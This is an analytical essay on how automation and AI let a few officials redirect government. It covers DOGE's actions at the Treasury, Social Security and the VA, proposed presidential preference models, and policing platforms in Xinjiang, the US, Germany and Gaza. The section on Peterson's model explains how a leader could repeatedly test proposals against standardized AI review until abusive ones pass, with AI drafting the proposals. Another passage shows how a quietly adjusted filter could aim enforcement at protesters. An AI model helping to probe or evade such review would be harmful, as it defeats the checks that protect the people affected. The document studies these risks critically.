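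The agency's inspector general, who provided the official count, told a senator that Leland Dudek, then acting commissioner, had directed the change and that the Department of Homeland Security had supplied the names (SSA OIG, 2025). Dudek and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, signed two memorandums authorizing it, according to Latin Times' *6,300 Latino Immigrants Listed as ‘Dead’ by Trump Administration*.

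Apart from those signatures, the plan needed a list and someone to load it. It's unclear how many technicians took part, but the work can't have required many. If a clerk needed five minutes to record each death by hand, 13 clerks could have finished in a 40-hour week. Software may have saved some typing, but the plan relied mainly on the banks, employers and other agencies that act on the death records. They could put pressure on immigrants without agreeing to do so, just by continuing to treat the records as accurate.

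Greg Pearre, a senior executive who oversaw hundreds of the agency's technology staff, objected to the plan. He told Scott Coulter, the chief information officer Musk had installed, that it was illegal and cruel, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration overrode Social Security staff to list immigrants as dead*. The agency made the entries anyway, and two days later security guards arrived at Pearre's office.

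The government gave more than one reason for choosing these people. A White House official told Axios (*Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool*, 2025) that they were on the FBI's terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. Fortune reported that the list included minors, and that current and former employees feared bad data could put American citizens on it too. The SSA later told its inspector general that, according to Homeland Security, the immigrants' permission to stay had ended. Even if that is true, it does not indicate that a person is dead, and it is a much weaker reason than suspected terrorism for cutting off someone's bank account.

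Most of the damage probably came through banks and employers, because few of the people listed received public money. According to White House figures in Latin Times, about 1,000 were on Medicaid, 41 received unemployment insurance and 22 received student loans.

Some of the immigrants went to Social Security offices with driving licences and work permits to prove that they were alive. Staff had taken more than 30 of them off the list by 18 April, according to Newser's *Immigrants Deemed Dead Show Up at SSA Offices* (2025). Street-level officials can make this kind of correction, but it reached only about one in 200 of the people affected. The offices could restore only people who turned up with the right papers, after an order from the top had changed the whole group's records at once.

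The listing lasted about two months, until the agency updated its records in early June so that none of the group appeared as dead. SSA OIG doesn't explain the reversal. Reporters had exposed the plan within days, and a senator had asked for an investigation on 30 April, but it's hard to tell whether either prompted the change.

The pressure on these immigrants may have continued in a milder form. From 23 June the SSA marked their records with a new indicator for people without current immigration status. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a *New York Times* report that the agency had listed them as "unverified" in the system that financial institutions use to check Social Security numbers. An "unverified" label is easier to defend than a false record of death, but a bank might still turn the person away. The inspector general's office told the senator in August that it didn't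 plan to investigate further.

### An AI tool for cancelling veterans' contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care and other services to veterans, and buys many of the things it needs from private companies. In February 2025 a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, started at the VA on 17 March and the next day wrote a tool to find contracts the department could do without, according to ProPublica. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government and used AI to help write the code.

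The tool had a language model label contracts as "munchable" if they weren't "directly supporting patient care". That instruction was in effect a new purchasing policy for the department, and one engineer had written it in a day. Hospitals need many things that don't obviously support patient care directly. Another ProPublica article, on the tool's instructions, reported that the tool had flagged internet service, for example.

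The model also extracted contract values incorrectly. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Truthout. Together they would have appeared to cost over $34 billion, so an official looking for large savings could easily have started with the wrong contracts.

The VA's press secretary said in Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts* that the department was reviewing all 76,000 of its contracts and cancelled or reduced one only after multiple reviews by employees. Those reviews would be a safeguard if the employees had time to read the contracts. Finishing within the 30 days would have meant reviewing more than 2,500 a day, and Lavingia thought a manual review in that time was impossible. If the employees mainly examined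 contracts the tool had flagged, they could still decide to keep the internet service, but his instruction to the tool determined which contracts were at risk of being cancelled or reduced.

It's unclear whether anyone inside the VA objected to the tool at the time. ProPublica reported that after the press described it, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans.

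The VA had cancelled some 600 contracts, under 1% of its total, by the time GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described the case. They included contracts for gene-sequencing devices used to develop cancer treatments and for tools to improve nursing care. The department had not disclosed how much AI influenced which contracts it cancelled, and officials might have cancelled many of the same ones without AI.

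Lavingia left DOGE after nearly two months and told ProPublica, "I'm sure mistakes were made." Nothing suggests that his departure led to the cancellations being reversed, or that a court or auditor reversed them.

Of the three cases, only this one involved AI in the modern sense, and the software couldn't cancel anything by itself. If an AI agent had been able to send the termination notices, some hospitals might have lost internet access before anyone noticed that the instruction was too broad.

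### Whether the officials made a difference

| Case | Who started it | Who objected | How long it ran | Known effect | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | Katz and Krause; department leaders approved a narrower version | Lebryk | Flagging began on 31 January 2025; its end date is unclear | One payment held | Lebryk's refusal, the State Department's decisions and court orders |
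| Death records | Dudek and Noem | Pearre | About two months | 6,231 people listed as dead | The SSA reversed it; its reason is unclear |
| VA contract tool | Lavingia, under a presidential order | Unclear inside the VA; two senators afterwards | Lavingia stayed nearly two months | About 600 contracts cancelled, an unknown number because of the tool | No known reversal |

The contract tool is the clearest case of software reducing the number of people needed to make a change. It let one engineer screen tens of thousands of contracts, which would otherwise have taken a large staff, and apply a single idea of what was unnecessary to all of them. At the Treasury, automation had concentrated most federal payments in one bureau. That made the bureau an attractive place to intervene, but Krause still had to go through several people to affect the payments. Using the death records took few people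 mainly because so many institutions already trusted them.

Lebryk and Pearre both objected early that what the appointees wanted was illegal. Lebryk had more effect because he was acting secretary and the appointees needed his agreement, whereas the agency could go ahead without Pearre's consent, even though he had hundreds of staff. Lebryk's refusal still delayed the appointees only briefly, since he was gone within about a week and Krause soon took over his duties.

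Having many officials in place didn't prevent harm either. The aid freeze went ahead through the State Department's ordinary authority over USAID, without special control of the Treasury's software. The VA cancelled hundreds of contracts after what it described as multiple reviews. Australia's earlier Robodebt scheme, which used software to claim money back from benefit recipients, went ahead despite internal legal warnings that a Royal Commission later documented. Some officials evidently knew of the problem but lacked the power or the will to act.

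Robodebt and MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, may differ in kind from the three cases in the table, because an agency can harm many people with a bad rule that hundreds of its own staff helped to build and run. Either system would count as a case of a few people redirecting the state only if official records showed who approved the method, who knew it was faulty and who could have switched it off. The number of people affected and the money repaid matter for judging the harm, but they don't show whether a few people were in control.

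Courts were the fastest outside check to act with any force. The first order in the Treasury case came a day after the states sued. But the judges mostly dealt with who could see the data, because access to it was the injury the states could show. Claimants whose payments an agency had quietly delayed might find it harder to prove any injury. GAO's auditors learned far more about the Treasury's systems than the court had, but GAO published its findings in April 2026, more than a year after Elez had left. The SSA's inspector general reported on the death records after the agency had corrected them.

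Journalists revealed the Treasury emails within about two weeks and the death-records plan within days. They relied on insiders, including the source who described the emails and the employees who talked about the death records. Lavingia gave interviews about his own tool. If two loyal administrators had made a similar change and kept quiet, the public would probably not know about it. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often officials object and how soon outsiders find out.

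## How one leader's preferences could be built into every agency's AI

Each of the 2025 cases involved one or two agencies, and the appointees had to deal with whoever ran the systems there. A president who wanted the same control in every agency would have to repeat the effort hundreds of times. Rozenshtein (2025), an American law professor, argues in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could make that unnecessary.

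The lecture takes its name from unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Lawyers have mostly argued about whether the president may fire officials. Rozenshtein thinks presidents have always been limited more by a practical obstacle, which is that they can't know what nearly three million employees are doing. In 1952, Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

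### A model of what the president would want

Suppose the agriculture department is drafting guidance on organic food labels, a subject the president has never thought about. Under the arrangement Rozenshtein describes, the White House has trained a language model on the president's speeches, social media posts and executive orders. (Giving an existing model the same material as instructions might also work.) The department sends its draft to the model, which compares it with the president's known priorities for farming and predicts whether the president would approve. From time to time, White House staff show the president a sample of the model's recent answers and correct the model where the president disagrees.

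Rozenshtein calls this model "TrumpGPT". He thinks that even a diligent president can attend to only 20 or 30 issues, whereas the model would supply a presidential opinion on everything.

In an interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein described two ways the model could work (Goldsmith and Rozenshtein, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Career officials could keep their jobs but have to clear each decision with the model, or software could decide individual cases, such as disability and asylum claims. Rozenshtein guesses that deciding individual cases makes up 99% of what the executive branch does by volume.

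The clearance system gives the president a veto over officials, which is better at stopping them than at getting them to act. Officials can still refuse an improper order or leak it. If software decides the cases, the president no longer needs most of those officials, and they won't be there to refuse or leak improper orders.

### The emails to federal employees

Rozenshtein's real-life example is the "Fork in the Road" email that the Trump administration sent federal employees in January 2025. It told them to accept new conditions, including a return to the office, or take a deferred resignation. According to the lecture, DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to review and classify the replies. A later email asked employees what they had accomplished that week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was critical.

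The evidence for this is weaker than the lecture suggests. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that he was relying on public reporting and didn't know how far DOGE had got. In that conversation he also connected Llama 2 with the weekly-accomplishments emails, not the resignation offer. Sorting replies to a resignation offer is also a very different task from predicting a president's views on food labels.

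The episode is better evidence of how easily a government can read its employees' messages. Federal email systems are centrally managed, employees have little legal privacy in them, and Meta can't stop anyone from running a model it has released openly. Rozenshtein argues that a model able to judge whether a job is critical could also look for disloyalty or dissent. Its scores might be inaccurate, especially if employees knew about them and wrote more carefully. But even inaccurate scores could frighten officials, and if all of them were frightened at once, they would be a much weaker check on the leader.

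### Vague and conflicting wishes

Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train a model to predict a president reliably, and cited a hard case. In September 2025, during a campaign of strikes near Venezuela, American forces attacked a boat and then hit it again. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein thought Trump would have wanted it, as long as it caused no trouble. A model trained on Trump's speeches could easily have made the same prediction.

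Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable, but argued that the model only has to match the president's wishes more closely than the present chain of subordinates does. He expects it to help most in the remote parts of the bureaucracy and least with prominent decisions, where close advisers already know what the president thinks.

The president has also said the least about those parts. And general statements often conflict. A president who has promised both cheaper food and higher farm incomes has given the model conflicting guidance on import permits. Whoever writes the model's instructions would probably decide which promise counts for more. A few White House staff would then be making policy in the president's name on thousands of subjects the president never hears about.

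Sampling would catch only some of this. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year and the president reviews 20 random ones a week, or 1,040 a year. That is enough to estimate the model's overall error rate. But if a small programme accounts for 1,000 of those decisions and the model gets 200 of them wrong, the president has only about a 19% chance of seeing even one of those errors in a year. If staff choose the sample, that chance could be zero.

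Goldsmith also objected that officials learn by arguing with one another, and that a model of the president's past statements might cut those arguments short. He added that a sensible president might prefer some models to reflect a trusted defence secretary's judgement instead. He was also very sceptical that the US government could build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein conceded much of this, but thought that several models would still strengthen the president's control, and that even a presidency 10% more powerful would matter a great deal.

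None of these difficulties protects people much when a leader's wish is simple. Rozenshtein said it wouldn't be hard to build a model that scores every asylum application, and that a president could tune it to refuse everyone or accept everyone. That takes one setting, and nobody has to work out what the president thinks. The vagueness of presidential preferences is therefore less of a safeguard in asylum decisions than in areas like food labeling.

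### Information flowing up to the president

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, agrees with Rozenshtein that AI could concentrate power in the presidency. They disagree about the direction, because DiNapoli expects the greater power to come from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office. The president would use one interface connected to separate AI agents, each with its own classified or unclassified data. There might be one agent for each department, or one each for briefings, legal analysis and challenging plans. Keeping their data apart would limit the damage if one agent invented a fact about an adversary.

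His example is the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA vastly underestimated how many Soviet troops were in Cuba. President Kennedy could have used such a model for better intelligence and for advice on what to do.

DiNapoli points out that most limits on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president doesn't legally have to follow. Constitutional limits on searches and the law on preserving presidential records would still apply. Congress could also refuse to fund the model unless it logged the president's questions and its own answers.

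Better information doesn't by itself make officials obey, but a president could also use DiNapoli's model to check whether they were carrying out orders, as the Emirati cabinet's AI assistants are meant to do. It would therefore work well with Rozenshtein's model, because the president could use it to find where officials were ignoring the instructions that Rozenshtein's model issued.

The president would also depend on whoever decides what the model reports. DiNapoli worries that sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, could leave a president in an echo chamber. His claim that such a model is inevitable seems too strong. It rests largely on the growing use of AI by company executives and federal agencies. That trend makes it likely that presidents will consult AI, but it is weaker evidence that every department will hand over its data.

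### Changing policy without changing the staff

A system that one president builds will pass to the next. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, describe civil servants as ballast. There are so many of them, and they stay so long, that a new president's orders often have little effect until the staff change what they do. Schneier and Sanders suggest that Trump's purge of the civil service might be the last one a president needs. If AI replaced most of the staff, a later president could redirect a welfare programme towards one group, or immigration enforcement against another, by changing the AI's instructions.

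This is a warning about the future, and it applies only where AI makes the decisions. The next president could reverse the instruction just as quickly. That would shorten some abuses, but policy might swing sharply after every election, and a reversal does little for someone the government has already deported.

### Learning what passes review

Schneier and Sanders consider a leader who simply changes the AI's instructions. A good review system might catch that if the change were plainly illegal. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) asks how a new leader could use a review system that works.

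AI output is uncertain, so an agency that wants to defend it in court needs fixed thresholds, required reasons and logs. These make violations easier to find, but they also give insiders a stable standard to test cases against. Peterson imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to follow the law. The leader would have to persuade many human officers to apply the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, but with AI review, a few people could keep revising a case until it passes.

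Peterson's argument is a mathematical model with two decision-makers. The first, which Peterson calls "institutions", is a legislature, agency or coalition acting in good faith. The second is a later leader, who may be democratic or autocratic. The model has three stages:

1. The institutions inherit or set safeguards. These limit how many versions of a proposal political leaders can submit, separate the people who test proposals from those who put them into effect, and speed up appeals.
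2. The institutions choose how many decisions to send through AI review (the scale, *x*) and how far to standardize that review (codification, *s*). They weigh the savings against the cost and the risk of an autocratic successor.
3. The new leader takes over the whole system.

An autocrat can try something clearly illegal, which succeeds with probability *F*₀. Or the autocrat can submit actions whose legality is contested, learn from the ones that reviewers flag, and use the ones that pass. Peterson calls the second approach within-form erosion. It succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η*xs*, μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without standardized review, and η is larger when safeguards are weaker. The chance that at least one approach succeeds is 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−μ).

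The results assume that codification deters open abuse, though each further step deters less, and that it always helps an insider who is learning what the system lets through. Codification can therefore make a country safer at first and less safe later. Peterson also shows that pressure to save money can push a government past any given level of risk if safeguards don't keep up. As the system grows, it produces more doubtful cases than human reviewers can handle, so the agency has to standardize further. A later democratic government may then undo only part of the system, because each further repair costs more and reduces the danger less.

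### A worked example

Peterson gives no real-world estimates, so these numbers are invented. AI review handles half of all decisions (*x* = 0.5), η is 1 and μ₀ is 0.05. Open abuse succeeds 60% of the time with no codification, and its chance of success falls as codification (*s*) increases, following 0.6e^(−3*s*), a form Peterson uses as an illustration.

| Codification (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Within-form erosion succeeds | At least one succeeds |
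|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 16% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 35% | 39% |
| 1 | 3% | 42% | 44% |

Once an autocrat is in office, the total risk is lowest when codification is just under 0.5. If one new leader in ten is an autocrat, the overall risk falls from 6.2% to 3.6% and then rises to 4.4% as codification increases.

Full codification is still safer than none in this example, but that depends on how common open abuse was at the start. If open abuse had started at 30% instead of 60%, full codification would have raised the total from 33% to 43%. A country whose courts already stop most blatant abuses has less to gain from codifying and more to lose.

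Scale and codification also multiply each other's effects. Suppose an agency has to raise codification in step with scale, so that *s* always equals *x*. Within-form erosion then succeeds 11% of the time when AI review handles a quarter of decisions, 26% when it handles half and 65% when it handles all of them.

Safeguards greatly reduce the total risk. With full codification and half of decisions under AI review, halving η cuts it from 44% to 28%. Peterson also distinguishes records, which let outsiders check decisions, from standard criteria, which let insiders predict them, although the two usually come together. Keeping full records but codifying the criteria only to 0.25 would bring the total down to 19%. But agencies also use standard criteria to treat like cases alike, and claimants would not welcome a less predictable benefits office, even if it were harder for an autocrat to exploit.

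The later rise in risk also depends on how many questions remain open after the rules are codified, and Peterson accepts that it may disappear if codification settles enough of them. That seems likely for a benefit such as Norway's housing allowance, where written rules leave little to argue about. It seems much less likely for a regulator choosing which companies to investigate, because the regulator can give a respectable reason for almost any choice.

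A preference model could make the problem worse by generating proposals that the leader would like, while the review system showed which of them would pass. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of passing, doing real damage and lasting long enough to matter. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds would be about 5% with ten attempts and about 63% with 200. Staff might take months to write 200 plausible proposals, but a language model could do it in an afternoon.

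### The democratic case for control

Voters choose leaders partly because they expect policy to change, and officials can prevent that change by stalling lawful reforms. Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why tighter presidential control is a bad thing, given that the president is elected and the bureaucracy isn't. Schneier and Sanders also accept that AI could help a new government carry out its voters' wishes quickly.

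The US Supreme Court has moved towards this view. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes the majority's reasoning that when power is used badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." In his lecture, Rozenshtein had already described an implication of such reasoning that he saw as a reason to doubt the theory. If the president should control the execution of every law because the whole nation elected the president, then a model that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions seems as democratic as government can be.

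An election settles only a few questions, though, and hardly anyone chooses a president based on organic food labels. Civil servants have no mandate on labels either, so a decent guess at the president's view may have slightly more democratic legitimacy than an official's own opinion, but a law passed by elected legislators has more than either. The democratic argument is therefore strongest where the law leaves a real choice, and it gives a president no right to override the law elsewhere.

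Goldsmith asked why anyone should speak of dictatorship if the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein replied that nobody is sure how to build such an AI, and that Congress may not be willing or able to require it. He also suggested that people imagine the other party's president with the same power. Another worry, from Peterson's model, is that an action can pass every legal check and still be part of an effort to weaken those checks.

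Caputo places the Court's decision in a longer conflict he calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to deal with things like railway rates and air pollution, but judges, legislators and voters can't easily follow what the experts do. The law has come to require more and more records and reasons in response. Changing one number in an American air-quality standard took three years and meant processing 700,000 comments. Making the president responsible for everything lets voters know whom to blame but doesn't help them understand any particular decision. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing."

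A preference model would leave the president answerable for millions of decisions they had never seen, but able to blame software for the unpopular ones. Caputo warns of "values laundering", in which a political choice passes for a technical result. He thinks AI is best suited to large numbers of routine cases with clear criteria. Where a decision depends on values, he wants AI to set out the options and elected institutions to choose, whereas a preference model would make the choice itself.

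Caputo is still hopeful about AI in government because it could also help the people who oversee agencies. Congressional staff could question a model about a long technical record instead of reading all of it. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each important AI system, covering its purpose, tests and changes. If an update significantly changed who gets what, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. A president could then no longer lawfully retune an asylum model in secret to refuse more people.

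Caputo also wants courts to presume that an AI system is technically reasonable if it has passed a proper audit. This might spare agencies years of defensive paperwork, but a fixed audit standard is the kind of test that Peterson expects a bad successor to learn to pass. Caputo would let people challenge an audited system by showing a specific flaw. In Peterson's model, that protects them only if the challenge succeeds before the abuse has had its effect.

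## Data platforms that tell police and enforcement officers whom to pursue

A benefits agency can cut off a claimant by changing a number in a computer, but an arrest still requires people to find someone and take them away. Police and immigration agencies have therefore mostly automated the earlier step of choosing whom to pursue. Officers used to make much of that choice themselves, using tips, patrols and local files, but on a data platform the choice is largely made by whoever sets the filters.

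### From joined databases to a task

Suppose an immigration agency wants to find people who have overstayed their visas. A typical platform would work like this:

1. It joins databases that other offices built for other purposes, such as visa files, health-insurance records and vehicle registrations.
2. Software matches the records to people, for example by treating a visa holder and a patient with the same name and birth date as one person.
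3. A filter or score picks out some of these people.
4. An officer receives a name, an address and something to do.
5. The officer records what happened.
6. The result goes back into the database and can affect whose name comes up next.

At most of these steps, whoever configures the platform can affect whom officers pursue. A loose rule for matching records sends officers after the wrong person, and a new filter can send every officer in the country after a different group the next morning.

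Allocating visits by past arrests can make a bad filter look good. Suppose two districts have the same share of people who have overstayed their visas, and one visit in 20 leads to an arrest in each. If the platform assigns 80 of 100 visits to the north district and 20 to the south, officers will on average make four arrests in the north and one in the south. If the agency then allocates visits in proportion to those arrests, the north gets 80 again. The records seem to confirm that overstaying is more common in the north, although the rate is the same in both districts.

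### The policing app in Xinjiang

The best-documented platform of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where the authorities have detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined the mobile app that connected police and other officials to the platform.

In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app's November 2017 version and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they recreated some screens and inferred others from the source code. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the app prompted officials to do at that time, but much weaker evidence of how the central system selected people.

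Much of the system seemed to run on if/then rules, as Norway's housing allowance does. If the person buying petrol wasn't the car's registered owner, an official had to find out why. Other alerts concerned unusual electricity use, long stays abroad and phones that had gone "off-grid". The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention, including anyone who didn't socialize with neighbours and seldom used the front door. Some types were religious, such as people who collected money for mosques, but most triggers mentioned neither religion nor ethnicity.

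Each alert came with a task and usually a feedback form. The form for high electricity use listed possible explanations, such as new appliances, renovation or farming, and included a question about whether the police should investigate further. Other forms had fields for bank details, relatives' phone numbers and any use of 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp. At checkpoints, the possible instructions were to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

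The app also monitored the officials, logging their GPS position when they submitted information. One screen let supervisors follow their subordinates' tasks, and another gave each official a score. Officials who fell short could be in danger, especially those from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detained officials they thought disloyal during the same campaign.

### What leaked records have added

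In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published secret bulletins about the platform's daily use. One covers a week in June 2017 in which the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps, criminally detained 706, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and had not yet dealt with another 5,508. ICIJ notes that the authorities couldn't locate some of the people flagged.

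Even if officials cleared all of the remaining 419, they overrode the platform in only about 2% of the cases they got to. It is hard to believe the platform was that accurate. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining only about one in ten, and didn't allege that any of those people had committed or planned violence. They detained one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister.

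China's government called the documents ICIJ published "pure fabrication" and said the centres were vocational schools that had helped end terrorist attacks in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch concluded from the app that gathering information to counter genuine terrorism wasn't a central aim of the system.

Government reports from 2018 and 2019 describe officials also using the data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. A list first used to choose whom to question could therefore affect who got a job, without anyone having to build a second system. The Intercept (2021) found evidence in a leaked police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, that the police also received biometric data from a public health programme.

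C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) still describes the platform in the present tense, as a system the authorities use to combine data from checkpoints, wifi sensors and biometric collection. It is unclear whether officials still use anything like the 2017 app, so its details are best treated as historical.

### ELITE and ImmigrationOS in the United States

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has worked with the data company Palantir since 2014. In April 2025 it agreed to pay Palantir almost $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. The system's functions include "targeting and enforcement prioritization" and tracking people who leave the country on their own.

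Officers use a second tool, ELITE, to choose targets more directly. It shows them a map of people they might deport, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" for the person's address, as 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* first reported in January 2026. The digital-rights group EFF notes that some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, whose programmes include Medicaid. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) couldn't establish from public records whether ICE bought ELITE as part of ImmigrationOS or separately. Immigrant-rights lawyers have sued for the contracts and training materials, according to 404 Media.

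Supervisors still seem to have a role in the process. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces part of the original report, users find people on the map and build a list, and supervisors approve the selections that go to officers. But some selections start higher up. *Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a hostile blog post about the leaked user guide, quotes the guide's reference to "groups of pre-defined aliens specifically targeted by Leadership for action". It is unclear how many people can define such a group or whether anyone else has to approve it, and knowing both would tell us more about who controls ELITE than anything published so far.

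The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, describes ELITE as software that produces "normalized address data". The department says the tool isn't supposed to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions and therefore doesn't count as high-impact AI. That classification exempts ICE from the stricter risk controls that federal policy requires for high-impact systems.

An ICE officer described a different use of ELITE in sworn testimony in Oregon, which Skinner quotes from 404 Media. The officer compared ELITE to Google Maps and said officers would go where the pins were denser, rather than to a house with one pin and perhaps a 10% chance that the person lived there.

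Scoring addresses can lead officers to target neighbourhoods, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an apartment block has 40 pins, each for a different person and each with an independent 10% chance of being right. Officers who go there can expect to find four of the 40 people, and have about a 98.5% chance of finding at least one. At a house with a single pin at 60%, they can expect an average of 0.6 arrests. Officers under pressure to make arrests will choose the block, although every record for it is weak. They will also meet many residents who aren't on the list. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that this kind of targeting strains the legal limits on arrests, which require grounds for suspecting a particular person.

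Officers may know little about the person they are arresting, as one case in Oregon shows. In October 2025, officers smashed the window of a van, pulled out a woman on her way to work and scanned her face with a separate app, which returned two different names. They detained her and about 35 other people that day, according to IBTimes UK. In February 2026, a federal judge ordered immigration agents in Oregon to stop arresting people without warrants unless they were likely to escape (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon*). The government appealed in April (Yoder, 2026, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*).

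The order restricts what agents do when they meet someone but does not change the filters. It also works only if agents follow it while their superiors ask for more arrests.

### How far ELITE has spread

*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that by September 2026 ELITE came as standard on every ICE deportation officer's phone. ICE had hired more than 12,000 new employees, and new officers could open the app before their background checks were complete. The government hadn't published the privacy assessment that the law requires. With access this wide, thousands of people can misuse the data, for instance by looking up an ex-partner, but probably only a few can change whom the agency pursues. Background checks would help prevent that misuse but would do almost nothing to limit those few people's control over whom ICE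 targets.

A senior ICE official said at a conference in May that agents in effect had a list of 20 million people on their phones, which let them find houses to raid and people to arrest faster, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. If 1% of those entries were wrong, 200,000 could send officers to the wrong person or address. US law on computer matching may require agencies to notify people and let them check such data before officials act against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public sign that ICE does this, though they weren't certain that the law covers ELITE.

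ICE is still expanding its use of Palantir's software. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported in August that the agency wants to add records from LexisNexis, a company that sells personal data. In October, ICE dropped a competition for the system that tracks visa screening and moved it to a Palantir platform, although problems from a 2022 audit of the records were unresolved, according to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026). If ICE links these datasets to ELITE, one filter will reach more people. The agency will also depend more on a single supplier.

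### The German ruling on police data analysis

Police in several German states also use Palantir's software. Police in Hesse have used a version called hessenDATA since 2017. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, struck down Hamburg's law on automated police data analysis and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own.

The court accepted that police can have good reasons to join their databases, such as preventing serious crimes when time is short. But it treated the analysis as a separate intrusion from collecting the data, because software can produce new knowledge about people from old records, including some people who have never given the police a reason to suspect them. The court held that the seriousness of the intrusion depends on which data and methods the police may use. Looking up links between known suspects is fairly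 mild, while an open-ended search that scores people by how dangerous they might be is much more serious. Police may use such intrusive methods only if specific facts point to a danger to something as important as a person's life.

The state parliament has to lay down the main conditions in law, which limits the people who set filters as well as the officers who make arrests. A police chief who wants to search more data for weaker reasons can't lawfully do so just by changing a setting. The limit works in practice only if someone checks the searches afterwards.

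The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German legal organization that coordinated the Hesse and Hamburg complaints, also challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's law in 2022 and Bavaria's in July 2025. One of its objections to the Bavarian law is that the analysis can include data about witnesses and victims. The American dispute is partly about whether ELITE counts as a serious system. Under German law, the rules depend on what data and methods the police use, so it is harder for an agency to escape them by calling its software an address tool.

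### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most extreme reported use of such a list is military. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said a person often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

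The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal conditions.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. If the officers' account is right, the review required almost no one's cooperation, whereas under the army's account analysts still made the decisions and Lavender was closer to a digitized record. The army could largely settle the question by publishing how long the reviews took and how often analysts rejected a name, but it has obvious military reasons not to.

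### What an officer with a name and a task can refuse

An officer who receives a name and an address can refuse to go, go and find nobody, or decide at the door that an arrest isn't justified. It is much harder for the officer to judge the list as a whole. Suppose 2% of people with expired visas have joined protests against the government, and someone quietly adjusts the filter so that protesters make up 40% of the tasks. Everyone on the list has overstayed, so each arrest looks lawful on its own. An officer with five tasks a week would meet about two protesters, and might not know that they had protested. An analyst who could see 1,000 tasks would find about 400 protesters instead of the expected 20.

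The leader still needs hundreds of officers to make the arrests. But the officers don't have to agree with the purpose of the arrests, or even know it, and they can't refuse an improper order unless they recognize that it is improper. Only the few people who see the whole list of targets could recognize that. The platform therefore reduces the number of people who must cooperate in choosing targets much more than the number who must cooperate in arresting them.

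Officers work around these systems, even where it is dangerous. In mid-2019 an official in Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch how the work had changed. At first, if officials marked someone as suspicious, the village committee and the police took the person away. Later, officials had arrest quotas and picked up drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. By the time of the interview, they rarely marked anyone. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked him whether he had just been working in the fields, and when he said yes, they entered that. The official wasn't sure whether they did this out of conscience or exhaustion.

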